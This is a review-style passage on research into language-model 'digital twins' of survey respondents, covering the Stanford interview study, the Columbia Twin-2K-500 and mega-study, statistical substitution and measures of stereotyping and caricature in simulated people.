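The recruitment firm Bovitz found participants through an online panel that people choose to join, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In the summer of 2024, each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then filled in questionnaires, played economic games for money and took part in five short experiments. They earned $60, plus $30 if they repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. According to Bovitz, 1,458 people finished the first session. The study includes only the 1,052 who also finished the second, and they were somewhat more educated and more Democratic than the quota targets.

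The interviewer followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, which conducts long interviews about life in the United States. Park and colleagues wanted a script they hadn't written so that they couldn't tailor the questions to their own tests. The script has 99 questions on subjects such as childhood, health, money, race and the police, each with a time limit. After each answer, GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up question. If someone said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about their favorite trails, but if someone said they were a dentist, it moved on. Each person was asked about 82 follow-up questions.

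To emulate a participant in the latest version of the study, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the interview transcript and up to four survey questions at a time. They instructed the model to answer "exactly as this person would", using only what it could infer from the material, and to pick from the listed options. For comparison, the team built emulations from five demographic facts, from a paragraph participants had written about themselves, from their questionnaire answers, and from the questionnaire and interview together. When they gave the model questionnaire answers, they left out the questions it was being tested on and, for personality, every question about the same trait.

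The main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on topics such as gun permits, confidence in banks and whether the person has a supervisor at work. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly.

### How the headline figure changed

The best-known result from the first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, is that the emulations replicated participants' survey answers "85% as accurately" as the participants themselves did two weeks later, in the words of *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team. In a revised version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues reported 83% for emulations based on interviews, 82% for questionnaires, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics alone.

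The figure for interviews probably fell because the test became stricter. The first version used 177 questions, some of them almost the same as interview questions. For example, the survey and the interview both asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up, so a model could look up the answer. The team compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions. With the current model, putting them back would raise the accuracy of the interview-based twins from 69.4% to 72.4%.

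The latest version also replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o needed to write notes on each participant from the viewpoints of a psychologist, a behavioral economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and then reason through every answer option. Claude Opus 5.5 does just as well without these steps. The table shows how often each model matched people's answers, and the normalized accuracy.

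| Information given to the model | GPT-4o, answers matched | GPT-4o, normalized | Opus 5.5, answers matched | Opus 5.5, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 71% | 60.4% | 77% |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% | 71% | 59.7% | 76% |
| Questionnaire answers | 64.9% | 82% | 69.3% | 88% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 83% | 69.4% | 88% |
| Questionnaire and interview | 68.3% | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |

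GPT-4o's normalized accuracy with demographics is 71% here, compared with 74% in the earlier revision. The newer model scored about four points higher with every type of input, so the advantage of having an interview stayed about the same.

Three of the researchers have since cofounded Simile, which sells panels of simulated respondents, and a fourth holds equity in it. The research team designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made revisions afterwards.

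### What 85% means

The 85% is measured relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, so it is not the share of answers the emulations got right. On the 150 questions now in use, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, or on about 119 questions. Emulations built from the two-hour interviews matched about 104, and those built from demographics alone matched about 91, so the interview added 13 or 14 correct answers per person.

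Much of the score requires no knowledge of the individual. Random guessing would match 35% of the answers, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would match 59.3%. Dividing 59.3 by 79.5 gives the second method a normalized accuracy of about 75%. GPT-4o did worse than this when it had only demographics, and Opus 5.5 did barely better.

Subtracting the 59.3% before dividing removes this head start. The interview-based twins then score (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%. Twins with both sources score 67%, and twins with demographics alone score 5%. These figures better reflect how well the twins reproduce what is particular to each person. They suggest that the twins are less faithful copies than the 85% figure implies, but also that the interview is more valuable.

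*Identity from the Outside* says that interviews improve normalized accuracy by roughly 15 points over demographics, and calls this the best existing estimate. That figure comes from the first version of the interview study, and the difference in the later results is 9 to 12 points.

The test–retest benchmark is demanding. On 108 of 131 questions, participants were more consistent over two weeks than an earlier analysis of the General Social Survey would predict from the questions' reliability. Some may have remembered their first answers, which a twin can't do. Park and colleagues also ran the interview-based twins twice for 200 participants. The twins gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants.

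On questions with ordered answers, the interview-based twins' predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.57 across people, and those of the twins with both sources at 0.64. People's own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. These figures estimate how closely the underlying opinions agree and are higher than ordinary correlations between the recorded answers, but they are still good evidence that the twins captured real differences between individuals.

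A conventional statistical program can do about as well if it has enough data. The team trained one to predict a participant's answer to each question from their other survey answers and demographics, using about 840 other participants' answers as examples. It got 72.6% right, almost the same as the twins with both sources. With only 200 examples it got 69.8%, about the same as the interview-based twins. Unlike the program, the twins can predict answers to a question that no one has answered before.

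### Personality, money and experiments

To test personality, Park and colleagues had the twins complete a 44-item questionnaire that measures five traits, then correlated each twin's five scores with the person's. The average correlation was 0.73 for twins built from demographics, 0.83 for those built from interviews and 0.86 for those built from both sources, compared with 0.95 between people's own scores two weeks apart. Correlating across one person's traits inflates these figures. When the team correlated scores across people for one trait at a time, the interview-based twins averaged 0.56, compared with 0.86 for people's own retest. The interviews clearly help, but the twins are much further from people's own consistency than the first set of figures suggests.

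The economic games gave worse results. In one, participants received $5 and decided how much to share with a stranger. In another, they chose how much to pay into a common pot that the organizers would double and divide equally among four players. With GPT-4o, the interview-based twins had a normalized correlation of 66% in these games, compared with 48% for twins based on demographics alone. But with Opus 5.5, the interview-based twins had 48% and the demographic twins 61%. The average error for Opus 5.5 was nearly the same with and without interviews, though.

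Within each game, the interview-based twins' choices correlated with people's at only 0.11 on average. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, so their behavior was stable enough to predict better than this, but the interviews contained very little information about it. They covered topics such as money and family, but no transcript stated how the person would play, and a model that read 200 of them found grounds for a guess in only 5.5%.

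The experiments tested whether groups of twins react to a change in circumstances as groups of people do. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident. Those who read that it was deliberate were more likely to choose a task about blaming the employee. The interview-based twins reacted the same way, but more strongly. Across the five experiments, the twins' effect sizes correlated with the human ones at 0.91 but were typically about five times too large. A researcher who used the twins to plan the medication study would therefore recruit 20 people per group, when the effect in real people requires 94.

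### What the interview contributes

When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of the questions and answers from each interview transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts had about 1,300 of the participant's words but kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics, probably because people reveal their politics and circumstances many times in two hours. However, the short paragraphs participants wrote about themselves were no more useful than demographics.

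The twins retrieve some of their correct answers from the transcripts, which state about one answer in ten outright. They infer others, sometimes loosely, as when a twin predicts a participant's view on the death penalty from the participant's remark that they are liberal in almost all situations. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behavior, but only 26% of those about politics. On questions where the transcripts did neither, the interview-based twins still did 5 points better than twins with only demographics, and Park and colleagues don't know exactly why.

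They also tested whether interviews make the twins fairer, measured by the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. In the first version, interviews reduced this gap from 12.4 points to 7.9 across political ideologies and from 3.3 to 2.1 across racial groups. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park said that with interview data the models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often".

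This result did not hold up well with the newer model. The ideological gap was 7.9 points with demographics and 6.9 with interviews, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Questionnaires reduced it to 4.5 points. The racial gap grew from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with interviews. The averages and gaps imply that interviews still improved predictions for every racial group, because even the worst-predicted group did better with them than the best-predicted group did without them. Participants' own consistency also differed by 3.7 points between racial groups, so the twins may be less accurate for people whose answers change more.

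The interview and the questionnaire did equally well overall, so it is hard to choose between them. But the questionnaire had the advantage of including questions very similar to the ones being predicted. For example, when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, the model could see their view of it for teenagers of 14 to 16. The questionnaire answers also came from the same session as the answers used for scoring. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against the second session instead, the questionnaire-based twins fell to 67.7% and the interview-based ones only to 68.5%. Some of what a questionnaire captures may therefore be how a person happened to answer that day.

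### Interviews with homeowners and a German panel

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to the Stanford study. The Stanford interviews cover many of the same subjects as the tests, including politics, values and family background, which may inflate the results even without duplicate questions. The study also has no comparison group that answered the script without the AI interviewer's follow-up questions, so it can't show whether those questions helped.

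Their own study addresses both points. They interviewed American homeowners for roughly half an hour about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions spoke to 139 people, and another 154 recorded spoken answers to a fixed list of questions. Professional interviewers spoke to only 24, because each method had the same budget of about $5,000 and human interviewers cost far more. The AI interviewer uncovered the most customer needs for the money, though people sounded more engaged when talking to a human.

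The team then built twins of the people in the two larger groups and had them react to real advertisements, mailers and marketing claims that the interviews had not discussed. Twins built from interviews predicted people's reactions better than twins built from demographics, so interviews can help even when they don't cover what is being tested. The follow-up questions produced longer and more detailed answers but made no difference to the twins' accuracy. Similarly, Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when they deleted most of their transcripts. An interviewer who wants to build a twin may do better to cover more subjects than to probe each one deeply.

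Deng and colleagues also asked people and twins to explain their answers. People tended to react quickly and intuitively, especially to pictures and videos, whereas the twins deliberated. Giving a twin the person's response to one similar task improved its predictions of that person's ratings. A company with a particular decision to make may therefore get more use from one relevant example than from a longer conversation about other topics.

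Kinzinger and Hartmann tried to avoid collecting new data. They built their twins from the Socio-Economic Panel, a German household panel that they consider similar to the records companies keep on customers. In 2023 alone, it recorded more than 900 answers per person. They tested three open models on 183 held-out questions and varied how much of the record each model received, starting with the questions on which people's answers varied most. Predictions kept improving with more data, but by less and less, and three-quarters of the record gave most of the benefit. Having the model reason before answering made it better at ranking people but no more accurate.

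The best accuracy was 78.8%, which can't be compared with the 69.4% for the Stanford interviews because Kinzinger and Hartmann give partial credit for close answers. Their best per-question correlation, 0.59, is more informative, and is about three times the 0.20 they cite from the Columbia mega-study, which tested twins on new tasks. The German panel asks about employment, family, household equipment and time use, and many of these answers are probably easy to work out from others in the same record. The result suggests that existing records can replace specially designed questionnaires when the new questions resemble the old ones.

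### Attitudes and expert judgment

The General Social Survey has been running since 1972, and its questions and results are widely available, so a model has probably learned how Americans tend to answer them and which answers go together. It can't have learned the participants' own answers this way. Knowing the most common answers would not be enough to predict individuals well, since giving everyone the most common answer from the public 2022 survey matched only 56.3% of participants' answers on the 132 comparable questions. But knowing which answers go together would help a model correctly predict dozens of a person's answers from a few remarks about politics. It would have less of this knowledge for questions that have never appeared in surveys.

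The format also leaves out most of what people do when they give an opinion. *Identity from the Outside* calls the study the strongest available evidence on whether emulations match their targets, but notes that it deliberately covers only a narrow part of the question. Nobody talked to the twins at length, and no friends or relatives judged them. Two weeks is also too short to show whether a twin's opinions would change along with the person's.

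Survey attitudes are a particularly poor guide to expert judgment. People can say how much they trust banks without working anything out, and no answer is wrong. Judging whether a building site will flood takes knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and a twin that reproduced an expert's outlook perfectly could still get one of the steps wrong. The interview script was not designed to capture this kind of skill. Harold Binney, the surveyor on the planning board, would get ten minutes for his life story and about two and a half for his work. He could mention drainage, but he could hardly explain how he reads a contour map.

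## Digital twins tested on new questions

Researchers at Columbia University built a public set of digital twins and compared them with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes. Many of the outcomes were new, to test the twins on questions that a model is unlikely to have seen.

### Two thousand people and 88 held-out questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, set out to create a dataset that anyone could use to build and test twins, because the Stanford interviews were not public. They began in January 2025 with 2,509 Americans from Prolific, selected to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 2,058 completed all four waves of questions, which took nearly two and a half hours in total and paid $37.

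The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 48 reproduced 16 classic experiments on biased judgment, and 40 asked whether people would buy various products at randomly chosen prices. The team built the twins from answers to the other questions and asked people these 88 again in the fourth wave.

Twins run on GPT-4.1-mini were 71.7% accurate, with partial credit for close answers. People repeated their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a normalized accuracy of 88%. But random answers scored 59.2%, and subtracting that from both figures before dividing lowers the normalized accuracy to 56%. Toubia and colleagues also tried other models, other formats for the record, and having the model reason before answering, but accuracy stayed between 67.9% and 71.9%.

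As a group, the twins reproduced about half of the classic effects. In one experiment, people judged a doctor's decision to operate more favorably if the operation succeeded, even though the successful operation was described as riskier. The twins all approved of the decision, whatever the outcome. In another experiment, every twin chose a safer, smaller prize over a riskier, larger one, while people were divided.

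These experiments are even better known than the General Social Survey, so a twin that reproduces a result may be repeating textbook material from the model's training data. The same panel has since answered questions that avoid much of this problem.

### Nineteen further studies

Peng and colleagues, a larger team that includes most of the same researchers, invited the panel back between April and June 2025, and 1,784 people took part in at least one of 19 studies. Different team members designed the studies, which covered topics such as news sharing, luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms. Some repeated published work, but others were unpublished or entirely new. Before collecting the data, the team preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a particular job.

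Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's record, and it answered the same version of each survey as that person. The team then repeated the surveys with less information in the prompt.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average per-question correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
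| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | – |

The model achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers without any information about the person. Adding 14 demographic facts helped slightly. Adding the rest of the 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 more, to 0.748, which could easily be due to chance. That accuracy seems close to the 0.817 that people achieved when repeating their own answers, although the 0.817 comes from the earlier experiments, not these questions.

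The record was more useful for ranking people, raising the correlation to 0.197 from 0.145 with demographics alone. A model given no information about the person still reached 0.080. The wording of some questions varied between participants, and the model was given the same wording as the person, so its answers could reflect differences that the wording caused.

A correlation of 0.197 is still low. If answers followed a bell curve, the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The twins captured some real differences between people, because the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It is hard to say how much better they could have done, since nobody asked people these questions twice to see how consistent their own answers were.

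One outcome shows how a record can improve the ranking of people with little gain in accuracy. After writing about a recent event, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control over their lives. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The predictions from demographics were already close to most people's answers, so knowing who felt less in control than others could remove little error.

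The twins also predicted averages poorly. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking ten people. Giving the twins more information about each person didn't reduce the error.

Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and technology, and lower for questions about politics. They were also lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, apparently because the twins tended to choose it.

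### How many real answers a twin is worth

Peng and colleagues also compared the twins with XGBoost, a widely used prediction program that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' records and real answers, then had it predict the others' answers. XGBoost needed real answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and from about 75 to match their accuracy.

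The best argument for twins is probably that they let a researcher with no answers to a new question rank people on it about as well as someone who has already surveyed 180 of them. When XGBoost used only demographics as inputs, its correlation never exceeded 0.18, even after training on 650 people's answers.

The comparison also suggests a limit, since XGBoost's correlation was below 0.29 even with full records and 650 people's answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the records contain limited information about these outcomes, and that it may be unrealistic to expect correlations above 0.3. That may be too pessimistic, because 650 examples are not many for a program that has to work out which of 500 answers matter. The limit also applies only to this record and these questions, and Kinzinger and Hartmann's German twins did much better.

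Changing the model did not help. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down did best overall. Those models are now more than a year old. As in the Stanford study, a newer model might predict these answers better without gaining any more from the personal record.

### Five ways the twins distort people

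Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study of fees and surcharges, for instance, the twins' average view of what was fair closely matched the human average, but the twins disagreed among themselves less than people did. Some of this reduced variation is sensible hedging, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how divided people were.

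Another is stereotyping, in which a twin answers as a typical member of the person's group. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the press release about the study, gives the example of answering as an average woman instead of an individual woman. In the study of fees, conservatives supported regulating prices less than liberals did, and the twins reproduced this difference but exaggerated liberals' support.

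The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think the model's training text probably represents some of these groups better. There may also be simpler reasons. Twins whose answers tend toward the middle will be closer to moderates, and twins that answer factual questions correctly will more often match people who also get them right.

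The twins also had ideological biases, which Peng and colleagues describe as "pro-human" and "pro-technology". They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. When people learned which ideas came from humans and which from twins, they gave the twins' ideas lower ratings, while the twins gave lower ratings to the humans' ideas.

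Toubia and colleagues had already found a large political gap between people and their twins in the first tests. About 45% of the people supported deporting more of those in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of the twins. DAPLab, a Columbia research group that worked on the twins, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of people produce more progressive answers. If so, adding more detail to a twin could make this bias worse.

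The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew far more than people did about fees and surcharges. In the earlier tests, only about 10% of people knew how many African countries there are, while nearly all the twins did, as in Zhang and Ma's study. The twins were also less prone to some common errors of judgment. People often come to prefer an option when a seller adds a similar but clearly worse one beside it. The human participants did so here, but the twins did not.

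However, some of the twins' errors don't look like an excess of reason. Earlier research had found that people share less false news after being prompted to think about accuracy. In the new study, these prompts had no reliable effect on people, but the twins responded as the earlier research would predict. In a study of default options, people were more likely to choose a green energy plan if it was the default, but making organ donation the default had no effect on them. The twins showed the opposite pattern.

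The effect of defaults on organ donation is a famous finding, so the model may have been reproducing the literature in both cases. That can't be the whole explanation, because published research also covers defaults for green energy, and the twins missed that effect. But it suggests a serious risk that a panel of twins will confirm a well-known result when real people would have cast doubt on it.

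The twins' errors are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for people and for twins. The actual effect on people fell within the experts' margin of error in all five experiments, but the effect on twins did so in only two.

### How the verdict hardened

In the first version of the mega-study (2025), Peng and colleagues judged that twins showed promise but were not fully "ready for prime time". In its summary, they stressed that detailed records improved the correlation and that the twins beat conventional machine learning models that had access to real answers.

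The later version calls twins "funhouse mirrors" in its title and warns of "an illusion of personalization". Its main theme is the five distortions, and it emphasizes that twins were barely more accurate than a model with no information about the person. The abstract reprinted in The Living Library no longer mentions the comparison with machine learning.

*Science Advances* published the study in early September 2026. Science News covered it on September 3 in Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026).

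The main results hardly changed between versions, which both report an accuracy of about 0.75 and a correlation of about 0.20 from the same 19 studies. The verdict became harsher mainly because the team gave more weight to accuracy and to the errors the twins had in common. The harsher verdict is fairer for someone who wants a copy of a particular person, but the first version's milder one still seems reasonable for someone who only needs to know which people are more likely to favor a policy.

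### Whether twins can replace some of the people

Inaccurate digital twins could still be useful if researchers could correct for their errors. Suppose a survey needs 1,000 people but only 900 take part. The researchers could compare those 900 people with their twins, measure how far off the twins are on average, and use the corrected answers of other people's twins to make up for the missing 100. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether this works. They call twins statistically substitutable if combining them with the smaller human sample gives a valid estimate that is at least as precise as one from the full human sample.

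They used an established method called prediction-powered inference. For an average, the estimate is

estimate = λ × (average answer of the extra twins) + average of (human answer − λ × twin's answer)

The second average covers only the people who took part. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the twins count, and at 0 they don't count at all. The second average removes the twins' typical error, so the estimate isn't biased if every twin is two points too high. But the twins make the estimate more precise only if their answers help predict who is above or below average.

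The possible gain depends on the correlation r between people's answers and their twins'. With an unlimited supply of twins and a known correlation, the variance of the estimate (a measure of its uncertainty) falls by a fraction r². At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.197, that is about 4%, the same benefit as surveying 4% more people. Making up for a missing tenth of the sample would require an r² above 0.10, or a correlation above 0.316.

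In an experiment, the relevant correlation is between the answers of twins and their human counterparts within the same condition. Wang and colleagues calculated it for 12 of the comparisons in Twin-2K-500, using the twins' published answers. The median was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%. They then repeatedly simulated studies that had reached 90% of their original sample size, and the twins never made up the shortfall.

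In a simulated study of 128 people that was 14 participants short, the twins with the highest correlation succeeded 18% of the time. Even that figure makes them look better than they are, because success required a correlation of about 0.33 among the people surveyed. The correlation in the full data was only 0.260, so the twins succeeded only when a small sample happened to overstate it.

In one of the 12 experiments, people were more willing to take a risk when a problem described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, a fairly good match. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins were practically useless for predicting who was more willing to take the risk. On the task with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect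 was in the wrong direction.

Personality questionnaires and ability tests may have little to do with these experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a question where knowing a basic fact about the person should help a great deal. In an earlier study, Democrats and Republicans had both greatly overestimated how negatively the other party viewed them. Wang and colleagues had six models answer as those participants, using facts such as party, ideology and age.

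The correlations were mostly higher than before. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4's estimates of how far each party misjudged the other were also much closer to the human results. But even when Wang and colleagues set λ using the complete human data, which a real study would not have, the variance fell by at most 6.9% for any model. When they had to estimate λ from a limited number of human answers, adding the twins often made the result less precise.

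Human answers corrected the models' average errors. With 500 human answers, GPT-4.1-mini's typical error fell from about 47 points to less than 4. But a researcher who has that many answers can estimate the average without digital twins.

### Where twins could still help

Wang and colleagues set a demanding standard that doesn't apply to every use of twins. Toubia and colleagues suggest using simulated people in pilot studies to choose which versions of an advertisement or experiment to test on real people. Some errors are tolerable in a pilot because researchers will then test the result on real people. But a pilot could still mislead them. In the case of the prompts about accuracy, a pilot with twins would have led researchers to choose an approach that had no reliable effect on people.

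Twins have also passed some tests that require information about the individual. In one of the 19 studies, people and twins wrote about a time when they had felt grateful or out of control. Each person's text was closer in meaning to their own twin's than to a randomly chosen twin's. In another study, twins that scored high on a questionnaire about minimalism preferred sparsely furnished apartments, as their human counterparts did. Based on that result, a researcher could try out a new questionnaire on twins before paying people to answer it.

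Digital twins may be able to replace some respondents when the new questions are similar to ones people have already answered. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.59, the best that Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained, would reduce the variance by up to 35%, so a survey could need only about two-thirds as many people. A researcher could check the correlation before recruiting everyone, because comparing about a hundred people with their twins is enough to tell a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.2.

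## Why simulated individuals drift toward averages and stereotypes

The digital twins in the mega-study answered too much like one another, and a detailed record of each person hardly improved their accuracy. To find out what such twins miss, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) split people's answers into parts and checked how well language models predicted each part. It used four public datasets, including the mega-study and the earlier Twin-2K-500 survey of the same panel.

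### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose Rosa rates how much she enjoys two activities on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| | Camping | Dancing |
|---|---|---|
| Average person's rating (the item mean) | 50 | 60 |
| Rosa's rating | 82 | 40 |
| Rosa's deviation from the item mean | +32 | −20 |
| Stable part of the deviation | +26 | −16 |
| Noise | +6 | −4 |
| Stable part due to Rosa's general tendency | +5 | +5 |
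| Stable part due to her view of this activity | +21 | −21 |

Rosa's rating is the item mean plus her deviation from it. Her deviation consists of a stable part, which would show up again if she rated the activity next month, and noise, such as a passing mood. The stable part combines her general tendency to rate high or low with her view of the particular activity. Rosa gives slightly higher ratings than most people overall, since her deviations of +26 and −16 average +5.

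Twin-2K-500 asked people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, which makes it possible to estimate how much of their deviations is noise. The noise in the two answers should be unrelated, so the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions equals the stable share of the variance. Across 49 questions the correlation was 0.612, meaning 61.2% of the variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. People's general tendencies accounted for only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points, and their views on particular questions accounted for the other 54.8.

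To score a model, Ahn and colleagues subtract the question's mean answer from both the person's answer and the prediction, correlate the two results across all people and questions, and square the correlation. This gives the share of variance in people's deviations from the mean that the predictions explain. People's answers contain noise that no model can predict, so the highest possible score on Twin-2K-500 is 61.2%.

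### How little the models recovered

The twins explained 5.28% of the deviations in Twin-2K-500, and the best version explained 4.44% in the mega-study. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the score never exceeded 0.036%, so the twins contained some information about the specific people they simulated. But in all four datasets, predicting each person's answers from the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, the averages reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, and the twins reached 89.0%. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that scored simulated people individually on several questions, and none had reported this comparison.

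The Twin-2K-500 twins recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only about a tenth of the stable variation in their views on particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of that stable variation, and not all of it, because earlier answers contain noise too. The 58% shows that these views are predictable, but it would be an unfair target for an emulation, which has to answer questions the person has never been asked.

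The next table shows how GPT-4.1 performed in the mega-study when given more information about each person. The last row shows a conventional regression that used the records behind the full personas to predict deviations.

| Method | Share of deviations explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, nothing about the person | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1, demographics | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1, psychological summary | 2.50% |
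| GPT-4.1, full record | 4.44% |
| Regression on the same records | 9.00% |

The full record scored twice as high as demographics but still left more than 95% of the variance unexplained. Changing the model didn't help on this measure either.

Fine-tuning brought the spread of the twins' answers closer to that of a real population, but the added variety was mostly wrong about who held which view. In the mega-study, the spread of answers to a typical question rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. However, the variation the twins recovered in people's views on particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points, and their average answers moved further from the human averages. On Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. Both models were fine-tuned in fairly simple ways, and the one in the mega-study was trained to reproduce people's answers to the earlier survey, whose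 questions were different.

### Why policy questions were easier

The twins' success varied greatly with the type of question. In one part of Twin-2K-500, people said how much they supported ten policies and then guessed what share of the public supported each. The table gives percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

| Questions | Stable views on particular questions | Recovered by the model | Recovered by earlier answers |
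|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Guesses about public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

People held nearly as many stable views on the other 29 questions as on the policies, but the model recovered almost none of them. One likely reason is that policy opinions are correlated, so a person's party and ideology reveal a good deal about their view of deportation. Most of the other 29 questions come from experiments in which each person saw one version of a scenario, and a personal record contains little that would help predict those responses.

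Another of the four datasets, a survey from the 2016 American election, fits this explanation. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the deviations on ideology and 19% on party identification, but only 0.05% on patriotism. The other political facts in its prompts were probably good predictors of a person's party but much weaker predictors of how patriotic they felt.

Some political questions are still hard, since correlations in the mega-study were lower for politics than for most other subjects. The answer format may also contribute to the difference between the first two rows of the table, because people reported their own support on a five-point scale and guessed the public's on a scale from 0 to 100. Ahn and colleagues say they can't tell from their comparison whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it.

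### Measuring caricature

A twin that drifts toward the average is too bland, while a caricature exaggerates traits associated with the person or the person's group. The same model can do both. For example, a twin might give the average answer to most questions but answer political ones like a stereotypical conservative.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early way to measure caricature in free text. They had GPT-4 write online comments as, for example, a nonbinary person discussing computers. For comparison, it also wrote as an unspecified "person" discussing computers and as a nonbinary person with no particular topic. A simulation counts as a caricature only if it shows both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that a program can tell the nonbinary person's comments about computers from the unspecified person's.

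To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues find the words that best separate the comments with only a persona from the comments with only a topic. They convert these words into vectors and draw a direction from the topic words to the persona words. If c is the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and that direction, the score is

exaggeration = (c for persona and topic − c for topic only) ÷ (c for persona only − c for topic only)

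If the similarities are 0.30 for persona and topic, 0.10 for topic only and 0.50 for persona only, the score is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the comments are as focused on computers as those generated from the topic alone, and a score of 1 means they are no more focused on computers than those generated from the persona alone.

GPT-4's simulated nonbinary people tended to write about identity when the topic was computers. Among the 15 personas tested on the online forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. It was also higher for general topics, such as health, than for specific ones, such as overcoming a fear of driving.

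The caricature measure can miss stereotypes. With no topic to discuss, GPT-4's simulated women wrote enthusiastically about their new vacuum cleaners, yet women had low caricature scores. The measure also uses no human comments, so a high score shows only that a simulation resembles the model's own idea of a group. That idea could be accurate, since real conservatives may well bring up politics more often than other people do. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many agents, later used both scores to test whether it could reproduce earlier results, but this doesn't supply the missing comparison with human comments.

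### Stereotyping a group and exaggerating a person

A model could misrepresent Harold Binney, the surveyor on the planning board, in two ways. It could stereotype his group by giving him the opinions of a typical retired man, or it could exaggerate Binney himself by having him bring up drainage in a discussion of library opening hours, although the real Binney mentions it in his column only twice a year. Researchers need real answers from other retired men to detect the stereotype, and a record of how often Binney brings up drainage to detect the exaggeration.

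*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares how much groups differ in human and simulated survey answers. It measures each group's difference as the share of its answers that would have to change to match the whole population's. The average difference for gender grew from 3.9% in people to 7.4% in the simulation, and for political party from 7.1% to 13.0%. For religion it rose only from 8.8% to 9.3%, and for race it stayed at 8.0%, so checking race alone would miss the exaggeration. Simulated opinions differed to a similar degree by all four characteristics, with the largest differences by party on most topics, whereas real people's opinions differed more by race and religion than by gender and party.

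A simulation can also misrepresent a group's views. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes earlier research in which models given a demographic identity tended to reproduce what outsiders think of a group instead of what its members say about themselves. That research also found that models made the members of each group too similar.

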